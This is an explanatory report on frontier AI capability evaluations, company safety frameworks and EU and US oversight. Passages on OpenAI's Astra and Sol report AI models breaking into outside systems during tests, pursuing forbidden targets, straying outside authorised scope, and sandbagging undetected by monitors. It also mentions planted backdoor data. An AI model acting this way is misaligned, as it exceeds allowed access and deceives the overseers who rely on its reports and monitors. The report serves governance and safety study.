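# Model evaluations as a regulatory tool for frontier AI, and the dangers that testing the model alone can miss

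## What capability evaluations are and where a model's capabilities come from

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Companies and governments use these tests mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The results help a developer decide whether to release a model to everyone, release it with extra protections, offer it only to vetted customers, or hold it back.

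Capability evaluation is new and largely voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump presented a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged in it to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. How much such testing can achieve depends partly on how developers' training methods give a model dangerous abilities.

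### How developers make a frontier model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science involving expert nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes model development as a series of overlapping stages. New data can enter at almost every stage.

Before training begins, developers collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and delete duplicates and harmful content. Some also remove material that contains dangerous knowledge, a step known as data filtering.

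The developer then pretrains the model, which is the first and largest stage of training. A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

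In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images or well-written answers. They can also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, so a very small amount of additional data can change a model considerably.

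In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the training algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The rating may come from people who compare answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. A set of programming problems with a checker is training data just as a textbook is, even though nobody has written out the solutions the model will learn to produce. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 likewise includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning, along with machine-written text, in the text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

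Developers add most safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model's capabilities, at the end of development. They train some into the weights, mainly by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the weights, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and limits on who has access. Training can resume after release. Developers update their models by further fine-tuning, and if a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, anyone with the equipment can train it on their own data.

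### Why developers have to test

A frontier model's abilities form in its weights during training. In ordinary software, programmers write each function, and other programmers can read the code to see what it does. With a frontier model, researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers also cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Developers therefore have to test a model to learn what it can do.

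A single test may not reveal everything a model can do. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that the same weights produced significantly better results when the model was prompted to write out its intermediate steps. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) use this case to illustrate that a model can have abilities the research community does not know about.

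The origin of a capability can remain disputed even after the capability is discovered. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking skills that the company limited its release. According to the news account *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The blogger Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects instead that explicit and serious reinforcement learning was the main cause. An outsider with access only to the finished model could not tell which explanation is right. The answer matters because a list of training tasks would have given warning before any test if the skills came from reinforcement learning on attack tasks, whereas a search of the training data for hacking material would have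 raised no alarm if they grew out of general coding practice.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of training affects a model's capabilities. In *Claude Opus 5*, the newsletter writer Zvi attributes that model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biological threats partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. But this is product commentary, and the two models being compared differ in other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of the data.

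### Four kinds of test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's testing body and one of the largest evaluators outside the companies that build the models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out the main techniques.

Question sets measure whether a model can supply knowledge, instructions and troubleshooting in a given field. Experts write the questions and a marking guide. A second language model usually marks the answers, after the testers have checked its marks against those of human experts. These tests are quick and cover a wide range of material, but they don't closely resemble real use, and AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

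Agent tasks measure whether a model can complete a job with many steps. Testers connect the model to tools and to supporting software, called a scaffold, which lets it run commands, keep files and recover from errors. In a common format called "capture the flag", testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. As models improved, AISI moved on from capture-the-flag exercises to simulations of whole cyber-attacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks after testers told it to attack and gave it network access.

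In expert red-teaming, specialists test the model over an extended period. They may take it through the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or give it a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. This measures how useful the model is to somebody who can follow up a promising answer, and it can reveal things that no question set covers. However, it covers fewer topics, and testers usually run each scenario only once.

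Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available help, such as an internet search. Suppose that 12 of 40 beginners complete a laboratory exercise with the model and 8 of 40 complete it without the model. The success rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the uplift is 10 percentage points, though with groups this small, chance alone could easily produce such a gap. Of the four techniques, this one comes closest to measuring the real danger, because it records what people achieve with the model. But the organisers must still substitute a harmless exercise for the dangerous one.

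Which test a model gets depends largely on the time and resources the test requires. AISI describes starting with less demanding tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying. Automated tests take a few days, work with some manual probing takes one to two weeks, and full red-teaming or trials with people take several weeks. The head of policy at Palisade Research, a research group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. That will rarely be enough time for a new trial with people.

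### Capability, usual behaviour and safeguards

All four techniques can serve different purposes, and a result means little without knowing the testers' purpose. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do at its best. Other tests examine what it tends to do when nobody is steering it toward a particular behavior, such as whether it lies, resists being shut down or pursues goals that neither developer nor user gave it. Shevlane and colleagues call these alignment evaluations. Tests of safeguards measure how much work it takes to get a dangerous answer past the refusals and filters.

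A model that declines every question about growing a virus scores zero, whether it has no useful knowledge or has a great deal and refuses to give it. For this reason, some developers keep "low-refusal" versions for testing, with the safety training reduced, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testing these versions is also useful because a motivated user might remove the refusals.

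Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the report that accompanied two products released in June 2026, shows how large the difference can be. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, for general release, have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when its filters do not activate, and like Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, when they do. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would learn about the product on sale, but much less about what a thief could do with the stolen weights.

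Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Testers reword their prompts, adjust settings, add tools, bypass safeguards, allow more computing time or fine-tune the model on similar tasks. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. It can also make a model look stronger than it is if testers practise on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps the two sets separate. AISI says it has a long way to go before it could claim to bring out as much ability as a determined user might.

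### An invented gate

Test results inform decisions at gates. A gate is a point, such as further training, internal use or release, that a model passes only if it meets set conditions. The condition is often a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. The gate described next and its figures are invented, but its structure follows practices that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and each step involves an assumption.

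1. The company describes a danger: a person without laboratory training uses the model to grow a dangerous virus. Biologists advise that beginners fail mainly because they cannot work out what went wrong when an experiment fails. The company assumes that this really is the obstacle, and that the model could not help someone around it by another route.

2. It chooses a stand-in task, since a test with a real pathogen would itself be dangerous. Its experts write 200 questions about failed experiments with harmless organisms. The assumption here is that a model's skill on written questions about safe material matches its usefulness to a beginner at a bench with unsafe material.

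3. It sets a threshold. Trained virologists average 60 per cent on the questions, so the company draws the line at 50, which leaves some margin. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level.

4. It tests a low-refusal version, with good prompts and tools, and the model answers 86 questions correctly, or 43 per cent. The company assumes that its testers tried as hard as an attacker would, that the model did not underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging), and that the questions were not already in the training data (contamination). Chance matters as well. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all the questions one might ask, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 points either way, and the upper end of the range all but touches the threshold.

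5. It decides. The score is below 50, so the rule permits release with ordinary safeguards. A careful company would notice how close the result is and pay for a trial with people first. If it releases, it assumes that the model in use will remain in all relevant respects the model it tested.

The last assumption tends to become less reliable over time as users find better prompts, other firms publish better tools, and the developer updates the model. The usual response is monitoring, which means repeated testing and observation during training and after release. AISI suggests new tests when a developer adds tools or lets customers fine-tune a model, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers treat a result as valid only for a limited time. During training, developers can also run small tests at intervals to look for sudden jumps in capability.

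Some gates need less work than this. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older one that the company has already judged safe, the company may reasonably stop there.

### Where the practice came from, and the question it leaves

Much of this scheme dates from 2023. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. They proposed that test results should guide decisions about training, release, security and what developers tell outsiders. A few such tests already existed. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued that governments should be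 involved because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and capabilities spread quickly. They proposed that whether and how a developer may release a model should depend on risk assessments, with outside scrutiny before release and monitoring afterwards. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early full set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

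Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and their proposals also covered training. After an alarming result, a developer might change the data or the training tasks, and regulators might one day keep lists of banned training approaches. In that design, however, developers and regulators would still learn of the danger by testing a model. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) proposes governing data and models together, partly because trends in model capability are hard to predict.

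Only one of the invented gate's assumptions, the one about contamination, requires anyone to look at the training data. An inventory of that data would clearly show a collection of virus-growing protocols, while a test finds the resulting skill only if someone asks the right questions. The same is true of a few documents that an outsider has planted to make the model misbehave when it meets a certain phrase. An inventory can miss dangers too. If Mythos Preview did learn to hack from ordinary programming work, its training data may have contained nothing that looked dangerous. Outsiders also seldom see a detailed inventory because, as Bengio and colleagues note, companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data.

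A capability evaluation tests a model after training, but some dangers are easier to see in the data used to train it. The evaluation may miss a danger that comes from that data, or from data that someone could add later.

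## How company safety policies turn test results into decisions

Companies that build frontier models set most of the conditions their own models must meet, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and eleven other companies have followed. In its framework, a company names the dangers it will watch for, sets capability thresholds, and describes what it will do when a model reaches one.

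### Thresholds and their consequences

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. At High in either of the first two areas, OpenAI requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development too, even for a model it never plans to release.

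Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one for automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of its competitors, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list mostly asks developers to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, rather than to adopt fixed safeguards. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will be conclusive or which protections will be enough. It publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months.

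Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "Critical Capability Levels". Under the September 2025 version, the company tests for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. Before releasing a model that has reached one, it reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the model is safe enough for a given use.

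OpenAI and Anthropic draw similar lines for biological and chemical weapons, but attach different consequences to the upper one.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company commits to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
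| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters, vetted access, red-teaming and security at least as strong as today's |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections of the same strength across more uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |

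Both companies measure a model's help against a fixed date in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold, and Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for novel weapons. Without a fixed date, each new model would look less dangerous because its predecessors were already in use.

### "Reached" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers and sets a threshold score for each test in advance. If a model scores above it, the result goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group may find that the model has or has not crossed the framework's threshold, or it may order a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and a committee of the board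 oversees that decision.

The company may conclude that the model has reached the threshold, because testers have seen it do the dangerous thing or something very close to it. Or it may conclude that it cannot rule this out. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold in such cases, even without direct evidence, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements.

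The choice between these two standards matters most when the evidence is unclear. If a company adds safeguards only after someone proves that a model is dangerous, an ambiguous result leads to an ordinary release. If it adds them unless someone shows that the model is not dangerous, the same result leads to stronger protection. The second standard, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to call the model safe, follows from OpenAI's view that any single round of its tests gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability unless it is low by a wide margin.

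The biology results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrate the standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help a novice, mostly by finding faults in laboratory work. On 322 virology questions, the model scored about 56 per cent, above the line of 31 per cent drawn from expert performance. On 108 questions about published laboratory protocols, it scored 41 per cent, below the line of 54. On 60 questions about practical know-how, it scored 63 per cent, below the line of 80, but it had declined to answer many of them fully. When OpenAI counted every such response as a success, the score rose to 90, so whether the model crosses the line on this test depends on how the company counts refusals.

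After this adjustment, three of the four results exceeded their thresholds, and OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution. It added that laboratory trials with people might eventually change this conclusion. Such caution may lead a company to restrict a model that is harmless in practice. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and a company that relies on such tests will find it hard to clear any new model.

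Anthropic faced a similar problem in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research in its policy at the time. But the company acknowledged in its log of changes to the policy (2026) that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, a precaution similar to one the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

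### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The conclusion drawn from Astra's cybersecurity results changed from one form to the other in less than a month. OpenAI defines a model as Critical in this area if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity level, in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

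On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It based the conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools, including training.

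The effect of the threshold is hard to isolate because OpenAI was also responding to a separate event. In July, agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the intrusion and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. It also estimates that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers.

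By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Details of those flaws might have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs scripts in Chrome, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and discovered and used two unreported flaws in the process. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These attacks are much stronger evidence than a high score, because they are a large part of what the definition of Critical describes.

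Besides the capability finding, OpenAI needed evidence about misuse and about Astra's own conduct before it could decide whether to release the model. In tests of attempts to talk the models into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI relies on filters, account checks and limited access to catch requests that the model does not refuse. To test conduct, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and placed tempting but forbidden targets nearby. In one simulation, Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough and released Astra on 3 September, reserving the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

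OpenAI itself reported a weakness in one of those safeguards, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform on a test and hide it, Astra could do so without detection. OpenAI had to instruct the model to do this, and it found no sign that Astra breaks safety rules more often than Sol. Still, OpenAI approved the more dangerous model when one of its safeguards had become less reliable.

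The order of events also departed from the framework. OpenAI had committed to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI still described the revision as future work. It had paused the Astra work that failed the new security requirements, but it continued smaller training runs under stricter controls and restarted the largest run on 28 August. OpenAI could reply that it specified the necessary safeguards during those weeks, but it wrote the standard when it already had a finished model, so outsiders had no earlier standard to check the result against.

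### A decision about capability and a decision about behaviour

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that the capabilities of another new model, Claude Opus 5.5, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For a model at CB-1, Anthropic's policy requires filters on dangerous biology and chemistry, exemptions only for trusted users, and continual attempts by testers to get past the protections. If Anthropic had found that the model reached CB-2, it would have had to extend equally strong protections to a wider range of scientific uses. Neither finding would by itself have prevented a release.

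The line between the two levels is difficult to test. CB-2 concerns a model that can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world, on a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. No company can test this directly, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from harmless tasks and expert opinion. In May 2026 it revised the definition to match the danger more closely.

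Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision was based on a kind of behaviour for which OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level. The framework covers such behaviour under safeguards: once a model is capable enough to do serious damage, the company must argue that the model will not do so on its own initiative. It can argue that the model follows instructions and has sound values, that people and monitors would catch a harmful act in time, or that the model has no access to the systems it would need. The company needs more evidence about behaviour when a model is more capable, because straying outside a task is mostly a nuisance in a weak model but could cause great harm in one with Astra's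 hacking skills.

These events have also led OpenAI to move its gates earlier in development, where they can stop a model before it is finished. In August the company began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and in September it proposed safety cases for training runs.

### What the policies require about training data

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by what a model can do, so neither has to establish what data a model was trained on before deciding whether it has crossed one. The data and training section of OpenAI's system card for Astra describes the sources only as diverse datasets that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI does not say there whether it removed attack code or virology. Elsewhere in the card, it attributes some of Astra's better behaviour to the composition of the model's pretraining data. The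 company evidently treats data as a way to shape behaviour, but it gives readers too little information to check that claim.

Data filtering can count as a safeguard under OpenAI's framework, although no threshold requires it. OpenAI leaves the choice of safeguards open and describes its examples as illustrative. A company may claim that malicious users cannot draw a dangerous ability out of the model, and showing that the model lacks the underlying knowledge would support that claim. Filtering would also take effect earlier than the other safeguards. If it works, the model scores lower on the capability test, so it may stay below the threshold and may never need the other safeguards.

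The framework only partly covers data added to a model later. OpenAI calls for a new assessment when it lets customers fine-tune a model or releases the weights, if the change makes the existing reports unreliable. Its examples of what testers should do before a weight release include fine-tuning the model, since attackers could do the same. But when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model that was below High, it ordinarily adds no safety measures unless it has reason to expect a significant rise in capability, so someone has to suspect the new data before the company looks for its effects.

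Anthropic's plans for the automated-research threshold include the closest thing to an inspection of training data. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with its constitution, the published document that describes how its models should behave. This search might catch an employee who planted data to corrupt a model. Anthropic has not designed it to find a textbook on growing viruses, which could be in the training data without conflicting with any statement of good values.

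### Companies that write and rewrite their own gates

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and their reasoning for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

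Vague thresholds were among the weakest points. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI does put numbers on severe harm, and its legal framework uses a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But OpenAI gives no figure for how unlikely safeguards must make such an event before they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies leave themselves discretion at important moments, for example by saying they "may consider" pausing development.

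These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The standard is also demanding, since the comparison industries have had decades of practice. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the scoring, so the top score applies to the old version.

The timing of tests shows how easily a company can loosen its own rules. Anthropic originally committed to test at least every three months. In 2024 it disclosed in its log that it had finished one round three days late. In the same announcement, it extended the interval to six months, arguing that a longer period would prevent rushed work. The change may well have improved the tests. OpenAI ties its tests mainly to releases and other major changes in how people use a model, rather than to a fixed schedule.

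The February 2026 rewrite was more consequential. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did, which could have required it to stop development even if competitors continued. It now promises a delay only in certain situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Even then, the obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so, so outsiders cannot hold it to such a pause.

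Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument also depends on the judgement that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which Anthropic has a strong interest in making.

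Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied to this kind of criticism that the policy had always allowed revision, including when competitors did not make similar commitments, although he granted that readers could easily have thought it was firmer. GovAI gave the change a qualified defence, arguing that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would break under pressure. That argument is reasonable, but it also implies the critics' main point, that a voluntary promise to stop was unlikely to hold once stopping became expensive.

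OpenAI has a similar exception. It may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical capability model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk against their competitors, their standards can fall together.

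Outside checks remain limited. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the company's case rests largely on the risks other developers already create. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information a reviewer would need. The company writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all frontier developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate.

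## How governments use evaluations

A company can loosen the conditions it sets for its own models, so governments have begun to build rules on the same kinds of tests. These rules differ mainly in the legal effect of a test result. A result may only inform officials and the public, it may trigger a duty, such as reducing a risk or publishing a report, or it may give a government grounds to block a release. In late 2026, neither the European Union nor the US federal government required developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. But the EU could order a model off the market, and a bill in Congress would make government review compulsory.

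### Testing by agreement

Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand access to models, so it tests those that developers choose to share. It has sometimes had better access than authorities backed by law. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, AISI had already tested Claude Mythos Preview while the European Commission, the EU's executive body, still had no access after four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to another model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, on its own initiative. Voluntary testing can therefore begin early and without a legal dispute, but the developer decides which governments get access.

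The nearest American equivalent is CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late 2024, under a still earlier name, it published results from joint tests with AISI of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the company's models. Such reports can influence customers and other government agencies, but they do not oblige the developer to do anything.

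The accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary. It sets no fine for a company that breaks its pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model "with systemic risk", a category that roughly matches frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must use up-to-date evaluation methods, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

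The Act does not require specific tests or set a score that a model must stay below. Each developer chooses its own tests and must be able to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same obligations.

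Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work, but companies could also use it to avoid outside testing. How easily they could do so depends largely on who counts as qualified.

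The AI Office has proposed a scoring system for deciding who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the proposal, which the AI Office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Evaluators would need knowledge of the danger in question, skill in testing models, and independence from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence is particularly difficult when the developer pays the evaluator. The AI Office published its response in October and describes it as its current view, which may change.

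In November the European Commission turned to embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. The open questions include what the evaluators may publish, on what grounds a company may delay or redact part of a report, and whether the report should disclose that something is missing.

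### What the Commission can do with a result

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Four articles of the AI Act contain the main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from the developer |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk |
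| 93 | Require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3 per cent would be only €3 million, so the limit would be €15 million. The Commission can also impose these fines on a developer that ignores a request for information or refuses access for a test.

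*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission will run its own tests. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the systems that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. This keeps the tests confidential and should make it harder for a developer to collect the questions and train its next model on them.

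When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This may count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because they gained their experience by working with developers.

Before it can block a release over a bad test result, the Commission must normally build a legal case that the developer has broken the Act or that the model poses a serious risk. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This requires a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence of an infringement.

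Developers do not have to get approval before releasing a model. Signatories of the Code normally send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, so officials may first read about the tests when the public already has the model. The Commission could use its emergency power before a release only if it learned of the problem in time.

### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date fits better, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs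 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* already quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, on requests sent that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published the following weekend.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety or copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen put the numbers at about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright and training data, which fits a total of just over 30. Some reports instead apply the figure of 30 to the copyright requests alone. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received requests, according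 to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

In the safety requests, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It enclosed guidance on conducting external evaluations. The questions concern a company's procedures more than any particular model's abilities. If the answers are poor, the Commission can run its own tests. In September it was still building secure environments for those tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

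### Federal testing in the United States

The US government also relies on voluntary cooperation, but it has put its security agencies in charge. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The process includes a capability threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

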